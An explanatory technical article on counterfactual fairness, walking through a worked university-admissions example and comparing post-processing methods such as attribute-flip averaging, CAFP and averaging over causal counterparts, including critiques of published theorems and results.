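# Counterfactually fair prediction from corrected inputs or outputs

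## What counterfactual fairness asks of a classifier

A classifier is counterfactually fair if it gives each person the same score it would have given if that person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed this standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* for fields such as insurance, lending, hiring and policing, where the data record past decisions that may have been prejudiced.

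A classifier is a program that has learned from past cases how to sort new ones. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history (the features) and return the probability that the applicant will repay (the score). Training fixes the rule that turns features into scores. Making the scores fairer without retraining the classifier therefore requires changing its inputs or outputs, which is usually called post-processing.

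Which attributes count as sensitive is a legal or ethical question, and Kusner and colleagues take the answer as given. They add only that the list of sensitive attributes should include the causes of each attribute on it. For example, if race is on the list, the mother's race should be too.

A small invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A university wants to predict which applicants will finish a degree. Half of them are women (A = 1) and half are men (A = 0). Every applicant has some level of preparation, U, which nobody observes and which has the same distribution among women and men. The university sees a test score, X. Men in this world have had coaching for the test that women have not, and the coaching is worth ten points, so X = U + 10 for men and X = U for women. The trained classifier computes

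f(x, a) = σ((x − 60)/10 + 0.5·[a = 0]).

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and [a = 0] equals 1 for men and 0 for women. A woman with 55 points gets a score of σ(−0.5) = 0.378. If she had been a man with the same preparation, she would have had 65 points and a score of σ(1) = 0.731. The inputs to the logistic function differ by 1.5, of which 1 comes from the ten coached points and 0.5 from the term that directly raises men's scores.

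### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing the term for sex, the obvious repair, only narrows the gap. Kusner and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness". In the example, the woman's prediction stays at 0.378 and the prediction for the male version of her falls to σ(0.5) = 0.622, so the gap shrinks from about 0.35 to about 0.24. The remaining gap comes from the test score, which still reflects the coaching.

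Real data have the same problem in less visible forms. Sharma (2026) points out in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all carry the information that a lender has removed. Checking each feature's correlation with the attribute does not reliably find such features. Sharma gives the example of a yes/no variable that is "yes" for some members of a group and "no" for everybody outside it. The variable may correlate only weakly with group membership, but a "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can learn to treat those people differently.

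Often no single feature reveals a protected attribute, but several together do. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, club activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. The variants carried no names, but language models still inferred ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers added the clues back one category at a time. Its F1 score for gender was 0.474 with languages alone, then rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Its score for ethnicity depended almost entirely on languages.

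The 18 models in that study also treated the candidates differently, although every variant of a résumé had the same job-related qualifications. Résumés with Chinese male markers most often came first, and those with Indian or Malay markers tended to come last. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, so their figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in actual hiring. Leakage also varies with the material. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found that gender remained strongly recoverable from a small set of word choices in German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. Ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

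One could go further and delete every feature that carries information about the attribute, but the university would then lose the test score, its only evidence of an applicant's preparation. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) borrow the example of a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. The genome encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in some countries, and removing a few genetic markers does not remove the information about ancestry.

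There is a stranger difficulty, which Kusner and colleagues show with a car insurer. Suppose that aggressive drivers (U) have more accidents (Y) and also prefer red cars (X). Members of one racial group (A) prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let the relations be linear:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that leaves race out and fits Y to X alone by least squares gets the prediction λX, where λ = βγv_U/(α²v_A + β²v_U) and v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. Since λ is not zero, the prediction moves whenever race moves the choice of car, and some people pay more because of their race. An insurer that fits Y to both X and A gets

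(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A.

Substituting αA + βU for X cancels the race terms and leaves γU, the contribution of aggressive driving alone. The predictor that uses race is therefore fair, while the blind predictor is unfair because it can't subtract race's influence from the car variable without race as an input.

That cancellation depends on how the variables affect one another. Kusner and colleagues' second case is crime prediction, where X is a neighbourhood and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more recorded arrests. Here Y = γU + θX, and the same regression on X and A keeps a term αθA, so including the attribute does not make the prediction counterfactually fair. Two datasets with the same columns can therefore need different treatment, depending on which variables cause which.

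### Graphs, equations and counterparts

A causal graph outlines such an account. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows form no loops. In the university example, arrows run from A and U to X, and from X and A to the classifier's score. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A by following arrows, which include the test score X but not preparation U.

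A structural causal model adds the equations. Kusner and colleagues define it as three sets (U, V, F). U contains the background factors, which no variable in the model causes. V contains the observable variables. F contains one function for each observable variable, V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes and U_i for the background factors that enter its equation. All the randomness comes from the background factors, so once they have values, the equations determine the observable variables. The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this theory of counterfactuals "structural" because it originated in the equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s.

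Unlike correlations, the equations can represent an intervention, which means forcing a variable to take a value rather than observing the value it has. In the model, we intervene by replacing the variable's equation with a constant. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, the barometer on an espresso machine is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure.

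A counterfactual combines the two by describing what an intervention would have done in a case whose actual facts are already known. Calculating it takes three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Work out what the observed facts imply about the background factors. The applicant is a woman with 55 points, and for women X = U, so her preparation is 55.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the sensitive attribute with the other value. Here, set A = 0.
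3. **Prediction.** Run the remaining equations forward with the background factors from the first step. Preparation of 55 with A = 0 gives a test score of 65, and the classifier returns 0.731.

The result is the applicant's counterpart, who is the same person in the model, with the same background factors but the other value of the attribute and the features that follow from that value.

Abduction sometimes returns a probability distribution instead of a single number. Suppose the university knew only whether each applicant had reached 60 points, and that preparation was spread evenly between 30 and 80. A woman who fell short could have any preparation from 30 up to 60. As a man, she would have reached 60 points if her preparation was at least 50, which is true of a third of that range. The model therefore gives only a probability of one third that her counterpart would have reached 60 points.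 The university's actual case is simpler because sex and test score together determine preparation exactly.

Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant only with his or her own counterpart, not with other applicants who look similar. A man with 55 points has preparation of 45, ten less than a woman with 55 points. A score based only on preparation would place her above him, so a comparison of women and men with equal test scores would show a difference by sex. Kusner and colleagues give the general form with X = A + U and a predictor λU. The predictor differs between people with the same X by λ times the difference in A, but it is the same for each person and his or her counterpart.

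### The definition

Write Ŷ for the score and Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) for the score that results when one sets A to a′ and keeps the background factors. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and attribute a that can occur,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and every value a′ that A can take. Both sides start from the same evidence, namely what is true of this person. The left side describes the score with the attribute as it is, and the right side describes the score with the attribute changed and all its consequences worked through. In the admissions version that *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, each female applicant must have the probability of admission that she would have had as a man, and each male applicant the probability that he would have had as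 a woman.

The definition compares distributions because abduction may yield a distribution rather than a single value, or because the predictor itself may be random. Kusner and colleagues also mention a stricter version, in which the two scores must be equal with probability 1. A predictor that adds fresh random noise each time it runs can satisfy the definition but fail the stricter version, because two runs almost never give the same number even when the distributions match. The two versions are equivalent for a classifier that always returns the same score for the same inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that A and U are independent and that X and A together determine U. It proves that a classifier is then counterfactually fair exactly when f(x, a) = f(x′, a′) for every person (x, a) and counterpart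 (x′, a′), leaving aside cases of probability zero. The university's example satisfies both assumptions, and its classifier is not counterfactually fair because it gives a person and their counterpart different scores, 0.378 and 0.731.

Any function of variables that are not descendants of A is counterfactually fair, because changing A does not change its inputs. Such variables can be hard to find, since a person's race or sex may have influenced nearly everything that an institution records about them. In the admissions example, preparation is not a descendant of A, but the university cannot observe it directly.

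Accuracy plays no part in the definition, so a classifier that gives everybody 0.5 is counterfactually fair but useless. A perfect prediction can also be unfair. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers whose chance of default depends on whether they have a job, in a world where some employers are prejudiced. A qualified person who meets such an employer stays out of work and defaults, but would have been hired, and might have repaid, as a member of another group. A bank that predicted every default correctly would pass the employer's prejudice on to the borrower. Whether the bank should ignore a real difference in risk is a moral question. Kusner and colleagues' definition assumes that it should, because it excludes the attribute's whole influence on the outcome from the score.

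Counterfactual equalized odds, a criterion with a similar name, requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people who would have had the same outcome without some treatment or decision, such as detention before trial. Unlike counterfactual fairness, it involves no change to anyone's sensitive attribute. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) develops a method to achieve it.

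### Measuring how far a classifier falls short

Few classifiers satisfy an exact equality, so it helps to have a measure of distance from it. Zhou and colleagues use the total effect,

TE = E[|Ŷ_{A=a} − Ŷ_{A=a′}|],

the average absolute difference between people's scores and their counterparts' scores. For a classifier without randomness of its own, it is zero if and only if the classifier is counterfactually fair. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) likewise measures the distance between the predicted probabilities for a record and for its counterfactual version.

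The gap depends on where an applicant stands. The table takes three levels of preparation and computes the differences before rounding.

| Preparation | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| 55 | 0.378 | 0.731 | 0.354 |
| 80 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 0.090 |

If the applicants were spread equally over these three levels, the total effect would be 0.193. The input to the logistic function differs by 1.5 in every row, but the function is steepest in the middle, so applicants near the borderline lose the most. The average therefore understates the effect on the applicants whose decisions are most likely to depend on the score.

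The total effect measures fairness to individuals because it takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose a change of attribute would raise the scores of half the population by 0.3 and lower those of the other half by 0.3. The total effect would be 0.3, but the average score would not change, so a test that compared only averages under the two interventions would detect no difference. Kusner and colleagues object to criteria that use interventions without counterfactuals for this reason, since strong discrimination in favour of half the people can offset strong discrimination against the rest.

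Its weakness is that nobody observes a counterpart. The university can look up the woman's 55 points, but her counterpart's 65 points come from the equation for X. An analyst who believed coaching was worth five points would give her counterpart 60 points and a score of σ(0.5) = 0.622, and would report a smaller violation for the same classifier and applicant.

### Where a correction can enter

Kusner and colleagues' algorithm trains a new predictor on estimates of the background factors. This is not always possible. Mishler and colleagues note that many widely used risk assessment tools are proprietary products of for-profit companies. Outsiders cannot rebuild these tools, but post-processing can work on a tool already in use. With a finished classifier, one can correct either the inputs or the outputs.

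The first is the inputs. The classifier receives a corrected record for each applicant, with identical features for a person and his or her counterpart. For instance, the university could enter every applicant as the male version of themselves. The woman with x = 55 and a = 1 then goes in as x = 65 and a = 0, and her counterpart goes in unchanged, so any classifier gives them the same score.

Some input corrections do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Sharma's method for lenders adjusts each suspect feature by an amount computed from the applicant's other features, and tunes these adjustments until no range of the feature's values contains too high a concentration of one group. This limits what any one feature reveals about group membership. But the method does not estimate what the feature would have been for this applicant had the protected attribute been different, so the applicant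 and a counterfactual counterpart may still receive different scores.

The second place to make the correction is in the outputs. The university runs the classifier twice, on (55, 1) and on (65, 0), and merges 0.378 and 0.731 into one number. Any merging rule is fair if it returns the same number for the woman and for her counterpart, who start from the same two scores with the roles reversed. Zhou and colleagues' method is of this type. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it alongside an earlier method that averages internal representations of the person and the counterpart before they reach the predictor. For predictions of quantities instead of classes, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) recalibrates the outputs of an existing predictor without retraining it, and also requires each person's sensitive attribute at prediction time.

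In the university's case, both routes start from the 65 points the woman would have had as a man. Her file contains her sex and her 55 points, and changing the entry for sex does not change the points.

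## Changing only the sensitive attribute

The simplest correction changes only the entry for sex. The university keeps the applicant's 55 points, runs the classifier once with her entered as a woman and once as a man, and averages the two scores. She gets 0.378 as a woman and σ(0) = 0.5 as a man, so her new score is 0.439. A man with 55 points also gets 0.439, because the classifier is run on the same two inputs.

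Her counterpart, however, has 65 points. His two queries return 0.622 and 0.731, which average to 0.677. Averaging reduces the gap between them from 0.354 to 0.238, and the total effect over applicants with preparation of 30, 55 and 80 from 0.193 to 0.129. Like deleting the term for sex, attribute-flip averaging removes only the direct dependence on sex and leaves the ten points from coaching in place.

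This method is practical because the university needs no causal model and does not need to know the applicant's sex, since it queries the classifier with both values. However, the classifier has to accept sex as an input. If it ignores that input, both queries return the same number and averaging them changes nothing.

### Which weights to use

The formula dates from at least 2019. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, weight each query by the share of the population that has that value of the attribute:

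f̄(x) = Σ_a P(A = a) · f(x, a).

Half the university's applicants are women, so both weights are ½. The aim is to give people with equal features equal scores, whatever their sex. Wang and colleagues call this "equal opportunities" and distinguish it from counterfactual fairness, which lets the features change along with the attribute. They renamed equal opportunities "equal counterfactual opportunity" in the journal version, *Adjusting Machine Learning Decisions for Equal Opportunity and Counterfactual Fairness* (2023).

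They illustrate the formula with simulated admissions. A coin flip decides each applicant's sex, men get two extra points on a test marked out of 100, and the admissions committee also favours men with the same test score. A logistic regression trained on 5,000 of the committee's decisions copies the preference. It gives a woman with 85 points a 0.67 chance of admission and a man with 85 points a 0.84 chance. After averaging, both get 0.77. (Equal weights would give 0.755. The printed figure corresponds to a weight of about 59% on the male score, although the paper describes the groups as equal in size.)

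Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that f̄ is the smallest correction that achieves equal scores for equal features. They measure the size of a correction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an old score p and a new score q is

p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Take everybody with features x. They must all receive one number q, and some have the old score f(x, 0) while others have f(x, 1). If w₀ and w₁ are the weights of the two groups, setting the derivative of the weighted divergence to zero gives

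q = w₀·f(x, 0) + w₁·f(x, 1).

The best single number is therefore an average weighted by each group's share of the people with features x. The proof instead uses each group's share of the whole population, which is valid only if the features are independent of the attribute. They are not independent in Wang and colleagues' simulation, where sex affects the test score.

Suppose two thirds of the university's applicants with 65 points are men. The smallest correction would then give everyone with 65 points a score of 0.695, whereas weighting by population shares would give 0.677.

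Insurance pricing still gives a good reason to prefer population shares. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, compare two prices. An insurer that leaves the attribute out of its model charges E[Y | X = x], which equals the average of the group-specific prices weighted by P(A = a | X = x). A customer therefore pays more if their other details suggest that they belong to the costlier group. The "discrimination-free price", which Zhang and colleagues credit to actuarial work by Lindholm and others in 2022, instead uses fixed weights, typically the population shares. Because these weights don't depend on x, the customer's details can't serve as clues to the attribute.

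A loan example in Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, shows the same thing in a linear model. Clerks set the interest rate at β₀ − x₁ − z, where x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race, with higher values for White applicants. The ZIP code x₂ plays no part in their decisions, but it has a correlation r with race. (All the variables have mean zero, and salary is uncorrelated with race.) A model trained without race learns

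β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂,

and so charges people for living in the wrong neighbourhood. Training with race and then averaging it out gives

β₀ − x₁ − E[Z],

in which the ZIP code has no weight. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) gives the general reason. A model that has the attribute during training does not need other variables as surrogates for it.

Averaging with population shares differs from deleting the attribute, and it doesn't always give the fair predictor closest to the original. It protects against features that matter only as clues to the attribute, but not against features that the attribute has changed, such as the coached test score. The lender or insurer still has to collect the attribute for training, although Zhang and colleagues develop estimates for cases where a trusted third party holds only a deliberately noisy copy.

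### Moving the test score as well

Wang and colleagues deal with the coached points in a second step. They estimate what a person's features would have been under each value of the attribute, apply f̄ to each version, and average again:

f_cf(x, a) = Σ_{a′} P(A = a′) · f̄(x_{a′}).

Here x_{a′} is the test score that this person would have had with attribute a′. The estimate is the other group's average plus the difference between the person's score and their own group's average. If the university's men score ten points more than its women on average, a woman who scored 55 would have scored 65 as a man.

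Her two averaged scores were 0.439 for 55 points and 0.677 for 65 points, and their mean is 0.558. Her counterpart starts from the same pair of test scores and also gets 0.558, so this predictor is counterfactually fair. (Zhou and colleagues' rule averages only the scores of the two people in the comparison, the woman with 55 points and the man with 65.) In the simulated admissions, the extra step changes little because the men's advantage on the test is only two points. With 85 points, a woman's score rises from 0.77 to 0.78 and a man's falls from 0.77 to 0.76.

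She now scores higher than a man with the same test result. Wang and colleagues accept such differences and call the second criterion "affirmative action". They note that a decision cannot satisfy both criteria.

They also prove that the second step leaves the overall admission rate unchanged, so a university with a fixed number of places would not admit too many people. The proof assumes that each person is admitted at random with probability equal to their score, so it does not cover a university that admits everyone above a fixed cut-off.

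Results on three real datasets show how much each step achieves. The largest dataset, Adult, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender and race as sensitive attributes. The middle columns of the table below give the average difference, in percentage points, between a person's score as a member of the advantaged group and the same person's score as a member of the disadvantaged group. The differences are signed, so one person's positive difference can cancel another's negative one.

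| Predictor | Only the attribute changes | Affected features change too | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 2.5 | 16.2 | 78.6% |
| Trained without the attributes | 0 | 14.8 | 77.3% |
| Attribute-flip averaging | 0 | 14.1 | 77.4% |
| Kusner and colleagues' algorithm | −14.8 | 0 | 75.1% |
| Averaging with adjusted features | −9.1 | 0 | 77.1% |

Attribute-flip averaging eliminates the direct difference, which was only 2.5 points. When the other features are also allowed to change, the difference is 16.2 points without averaging and 14.1 points with it. Most of the influence of gender and race in these data passes through other recorded features, such as education and marital status, and averaging does not remove that influence.

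The proportions differ on other datasets. On COMPAS, where the task was to predict criminal defendants' recidivism scores, averaging cut the full difference by about 65%. On German Credit, it turned a difference of 3.9 points in favour of the disadvantaged group into one of 1.5 points against it. In the original classifier, the direct and indirect influences had partly offset each other, and averaging removed only the direct one.

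The accuracy gains are smaller than the claim that the new predictors beat existing ones suggests. On Adult, averaging was 0.1 points more accurate than training without the attributes. On German Credit, it was 1.1 points more accurate, a difference of about three people in a test set of 250. On COMPAS, the two tied. The predictor that also adjusts the features beat Kusner and colleagues' algorithm by 2.0 points on Adult and 0.8 on German Credit, and tied with it on COMPAS.

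### CAFP

In April 2026, Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, proposed the same operation with equal weights under the name Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions:

f̂(x) = ½·(f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)).

Arévalo and Oliva describe f̂ as, to their knowledge, the first post-processing technique to put counterfactual fairness into practice by this kind of averaging. But with two groups of equal size, f̂ is exactly Wang and colleagues' f̄, and Grabowicz and colleagues had published the population-weighted version in 2022 as the "marginal interventional mixture". Arévalo and Oliva's additions are a set of theorems and a larger experiment.

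By one of the theorems, averaging moves each score by exactly half the difference between the results of the two queries. The results differ by 0.122 for the woman with 55 points, so her score moves by 0.061. Averaging therefore hardly changes a classifier that makes little direct use of the attribute, which helps explain why the method loses so little accuracy.

The experiment uses the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, with sex, race and age (split at 25) as the respective sensitive attributes. Arévalo and Oliva applied the method to logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points. It would be zero if the binary decisions satisfied demographic parity.

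| Data | Model | Gap before | Gap after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 18.68 | 11.57 | −0.32 |
| Adult | Random forest | 19.28 | 18.37 | +0.43 |
| Adult | XGBoost | 18.48 | 16.45 | −0.06 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 23.56 | 16.31 | −0.09 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 18.25 | 13.41 | −0.62 |
| COMPAS | XGBoost | 18.20 | 14.11 | −0.63 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 10.68 | 5.05 | −0.36 |
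| German Credit | Random forest | 5.99 | 4.30 | −0.06 |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 7.04 | 4.07 | +0.09 |

The gap narrowed in all nine cases, by 5% to 53%. The average of the differences in true and false positive rates fell by 7% to 92%. These results don't match the abstract, which gives maximum reductions of 38% and 45% and puts accuracy within 0.5 points of the original models. Two of the COMPAS models lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy.

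Other post-processing methods usually closed more of the gap but reduced accuracy more. For logistic regression on Adult, a method that adjusts decisions to equalise error rates left a gap of 9.09 points and reduced accuracy by 2.8 points. Reject option classification, which changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, left a gap of 4.61 points and reduced accuracy by 6.3 points.

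The largest improvement on Adult, from 18.68 to 11.57, cannot come from the averaging alone. Arévalo and Oliva report that the same logistic regression has a gap of 17.75 points when everybody's sex is entered wrongly. In an ordinary logistic regression, changing the entry from woman to man moves everyone's score in the same direction. If it raises scores, correct entries give women the lower of their two scores and men the higher, and wrong entries do the reverse. Each person's average lies between their two scores, so the shares of women and of men above any fixed threshold each lie between their values under correct and wrong entries. The gap after averaging must therefore fall between 17.75 and 18.68. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the threshold or the fitted model. The random forest's small improvement, from 19.28 to 18.37, is closer to what Wang and colleagues'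 results on Adult suggest.

### What the CAFP theorems establish

Arévalo and Oliva quote Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness and then replace it with a simpler condition,

f(x, 0) = f(x, 1).

They say they use "counterfactual" only in an operational sense, without a causal model, but the replacement still changes what the term means. Any classifier that never sees the attribute satisfies the new condition, so the condition amounts to the "fairness through unawareness" that Kusner and colleagues meant their definition to improve on.

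The condition can also reject a predictor that is counterfactually fair. The fair prediction in the car insurance example, (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, changes if we change A and hold X fixed, so it fails. Averaging over A = 0 and A = 1 makes it pass, but substituting X = αA + βU shows the result:

(γ/β)X − αγ/(2β) = γU + (αγ/β)(A − ½).

The correction puts race back into the prediction, so a price that was fair now differs between a person and their counterpart. Arévalo and Oliva's claim that averaging can only reduce existing disparities is wrong in general, because some classifiers use the attribute to subtract its influence from the other features.

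Arévalo and Oliva's theorem on demographic parity assumes that the features X are independent of the attribute A. Since f̂ depends only on x, its scores then have the same distribution in both groups. The argument is sound, but it holds for any function of x, not just one obtained by averaging. The assumption also fails in all three datasets, where the gaps after averaging range from 4 to 18 points. If X and A were independent, the gaps would be zero apart from sampling error. Arévalo and Oliva describe the assumption as mild, though they acknowledge that education, capital gains and marital status correlate with gender in the Adult dataset.

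Another theorem bounds the remaining violation of equalized odds, the requirement that true and false positive rates be the same in each group. The claimed bound is half the average difference between the two queries, taken among people with the same outcome. A classifier that ignores the attribute can violate this bound. Its two queries never differ, so the bound is zero, but its error rates can still differ between groups when their features do. The proof wrongly replaces a comparison between different people in two groups with a comparison between two queries about one person. The mistake matters in practice because Arévalo and Oliva suggest that practitioners use the bound to certify compliance with a regulatory threshold.

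### Swapping names and identity words

Text has no column for sex or race, so an auditor edits the words instead, replacing "he" with "she" or one applicant's name with another's, and compares the outputs. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure of this kind, "counterfactual token fairness", for classifiers that detect abusive comments. Its example is a classifier that labels "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

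Averaging the two outputs would make them equal, but not necessarily correct. If the classifier gave the two sentences toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, both would get 0.5, and a harmless sentence correctly scored 0.1 would become borderline. When only one of the two scores is wrong, averaging introduces error into the scores for both groups.

Editing text is also harder than changing an entry in a table. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) points out that methods based on word lists ignore grammar and context and miss subtle references to an identity, and uses a language model to write the altered versions instead. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely points to a single attribute. A name may suggest class or nationality along with race, so a difference in output after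 swapping names could come from any of them.

Much of the change after a swap may be unrelated to the group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) measured how the subjectivity of the language in résumé summaries changed when only the candidate's name changed. For GPT-4o-mini, in the pairs of groups with the strongest effects, the average change was close to zero and the average absolute change was about 0.11. As a baseline, the study also swapped names within a group and recorded the size of change that 5% of those swaps exceeded. For the most affected pair, about 5.3% of swaps between groups exceeded it. For this model and measure, the particular name therefore mattered far more than its group. A correction that averages over one name per group would carry much of that variation into its scores, and averaging over many names would reduce it.

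A language model's outputs can also vary between runs on the same text. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore scores the original CVs several times and judges the effect of a demographic change against that baseline. It indicates the demographic group through either the name or an explicit line at the top of the CV, and changes nothing else.

This method has the same limitation as before, because it leaves everything else untouched. The languages and hobbies that revealed gender and ethnicity in Tan and colleagues' résumés remain when the name is changed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) isolates such clues by keeping the declared languages constant and varying only the description of community involvement, activities and interests, across 620 versions of 20 résumés. If discrimination had affected which jobs the person got, even a perfect edit of every clue would not produce the counterpart's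 résumé.

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) merges a model's next-word probabilities for an image and a counterfactual version of it. It weights them by the model's uncertainty, on the grounds that a plain average could dilute the differences between groups. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead trains models on matched pairs of prompts. Its tests include questions whose correct answer depends on demographic information, where forcing equal outputs would be a mistake.

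A model can also remove this information from its own prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), each of two models had a tool for sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. When told to ignore race and gender, a Qwen model used the tool in 30% of cases and a GPT model in 24%. In the remaining cases, they answered with race and gender still visible.

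## Averaging a person's score with their counterpart's

Zhou and colleagues' method, Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness, averages the classifier's scores for the woman with 55 points and her counterpart, the man with 65 points. Flipping only the entry for sex would compare her to a man with 55 points, who is ten points less prepared than she is. The method has three steps and works with any trained classifier that returns probabilities.

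1. **Generate the counterpart.** A function G takes the person's features x, their attribute a and the other value a′, and returns the features x′ that they would have had. For the applicant, G(55, 1, 0) = 65.
2. **Score both people.** The classifier returns 0.378 for (55, 1) and 0.731 for (65, 0).
3. **Average the scores.** Each score gets a weight equal to its group's share of the population:

f_avg(x, a) = P(A = a)·f(x, a) + P(A = a′)·f(x′, a′).

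Half the applicants are women, so the woman's new score is 0.554. If the attribute has more than two values, G generates a counterpart for each other value, and the average includes all of them.

Each weight depends on the value of the attribute, not on which of the two people is applying. At a university where only a quarter of applicants were women, the woman's score of 0.378 would get a weight of ¼ and her male counterpart's 0.731 a weight of ¾, so both would receive 0.643. A rule that gave 70% of the weight to the applicant's own score would not be counterfactually fair, because the woman would receive 0.484 and her counterpart 0.625.

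The proof of fairness takes one line. If G is exact, the counterpart of the counterpart is the original person: as a woman, the man with 65 points would have had 55. Applying the formula to him therefore gives

f_avg(x′, a′) = P(A = a′)·f(x′, a′) + P(A = a)·f(x, a) = f_avg(x, a).

The same two terms appear in the opposite order, so the two people always get the same score and the total effect is zero.

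This argument holds for any classifier f, even one that is inaccurate, is biased, or doesn't use sex as an input. Without the term for sex, the university's classifier would still give the two people different scores, and averaging would bring both to 0.5.

Averaging over exact counterparts also leaves a fair classifier unchanged, because the classifier already gives a person and their counterpart the same score. The car insurer's fair price would therefore stay the same, whereas attribute-flip averaging changed it.

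For averaging to work, the university must know each applicant's sex and have a causal model that gives the right number of points, because errors in the estimated counterparts can bring back part of the gap.

### Why no fair score is more accurate

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the average is the most accurate counterfactually fair score if the original classifier is as accurate as possible. The proof assumes that U is independent of A and that X and A together determine U, both of which are true in the university example.

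Let Y equal 1 if an applicant finishes the degree and 0 otherwise. The most accurate classifier returns the expected outcome given the features and the attribute,

f*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a].

Test score and sex together reveal preparation, and preparation and sex together fix the test score. Knowing (x, a) is therefore the same as knowing (u, a), and f*(x, a) = E[Y | U = u, A = a]. Averaging over the groups gives

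Σ_a P(A = a)·E[Y | U = u, A = a] = E[Y | U = u].

The equality holds because U and A are independent, so each group makes up the same share of people with preparation u as it does of the whole population.

A counterfactually fair classifier has to give women and men with preparation u the same score, since they are one another's counterparts. Its score can therefore depend only on u. Of all functions of u, and so of all fair classifiers, E[Y | U = u] has the lowest expected squared error and the lowest expected cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers that return probabilities.

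If the university's classifier is correct, 37.8% of women and 73.1% of men with preparation of 55 finish the degree. A fair score must be the same for both groups, and the best one is 0.554, the share of all applicants with that preparation who finish. This score is too high for the women and too low for the men.

The theorem also explains why Wang and colleagues' counterfactually fair predictor, which gave the two applicants 0.558, is slightly off. The predictor averages in the scores of a man with 55 points and a woman with 65, whose preparation is 45 and 65 respectively. Their chances of finishing are not evidence about people with preparation of 55.

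If sex and preparation are not independent, the averaged score is still fair but less accurate than it could be. Suppose women made up two thirds of the applicants with preparation of 55 but still half of all applicants. The best fair score would then be 0.495, but the formula would still give 0.554 for both a person and their counterpart. Weighting by each group's share at each level of preparation would restore the optimum, and the score would stay fair because a person and their counterpart have the same preparation.

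### Tests with exact counterparts

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where the equations give everybody's true counterpart. In the simplest simulation, A is 0 or 1, U and the noise ε are standard normal variables, and

X = A + U and Y = X + U + ε.

Another simulation replaces X with X³ in the equation for Y. Two more have yes/no outcomes, and these use similar expressions inside a logistic function and double the effect of A on X. The main predictor is k-nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes of the most similar training cases.

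Averaging the scores brought the total effect to zero. Kusner and colleagues' approach of training a predictor on U alone did too, but its predictions had larger errors. The methods ranked the same with small neural networks. An unconstrained predictor was more accurate than any of the fair ones.

The theorem does not explain why averaging beat prediction from U. A model trained to predict Y from U also estimates E[Y | U], so with unlimited data the two methods would give the same predictions. The difference must come from how well each method estimates E[Y | U] from a limited sample.

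For k-nearest neighbours, a short calculation explains most of it. Substituting for X gives Y = A + 2U + ε. Suppose A equals 1 for half the people and the predictor uses five neighbours, the default in the software that Zhou and colleagues used. Five people with nearly the same U still differ in A, which has variance 0.25, and in ε, which has variance 1, so the mean of their outcomes has a sampling variance of 1.25/5 = 0.25.

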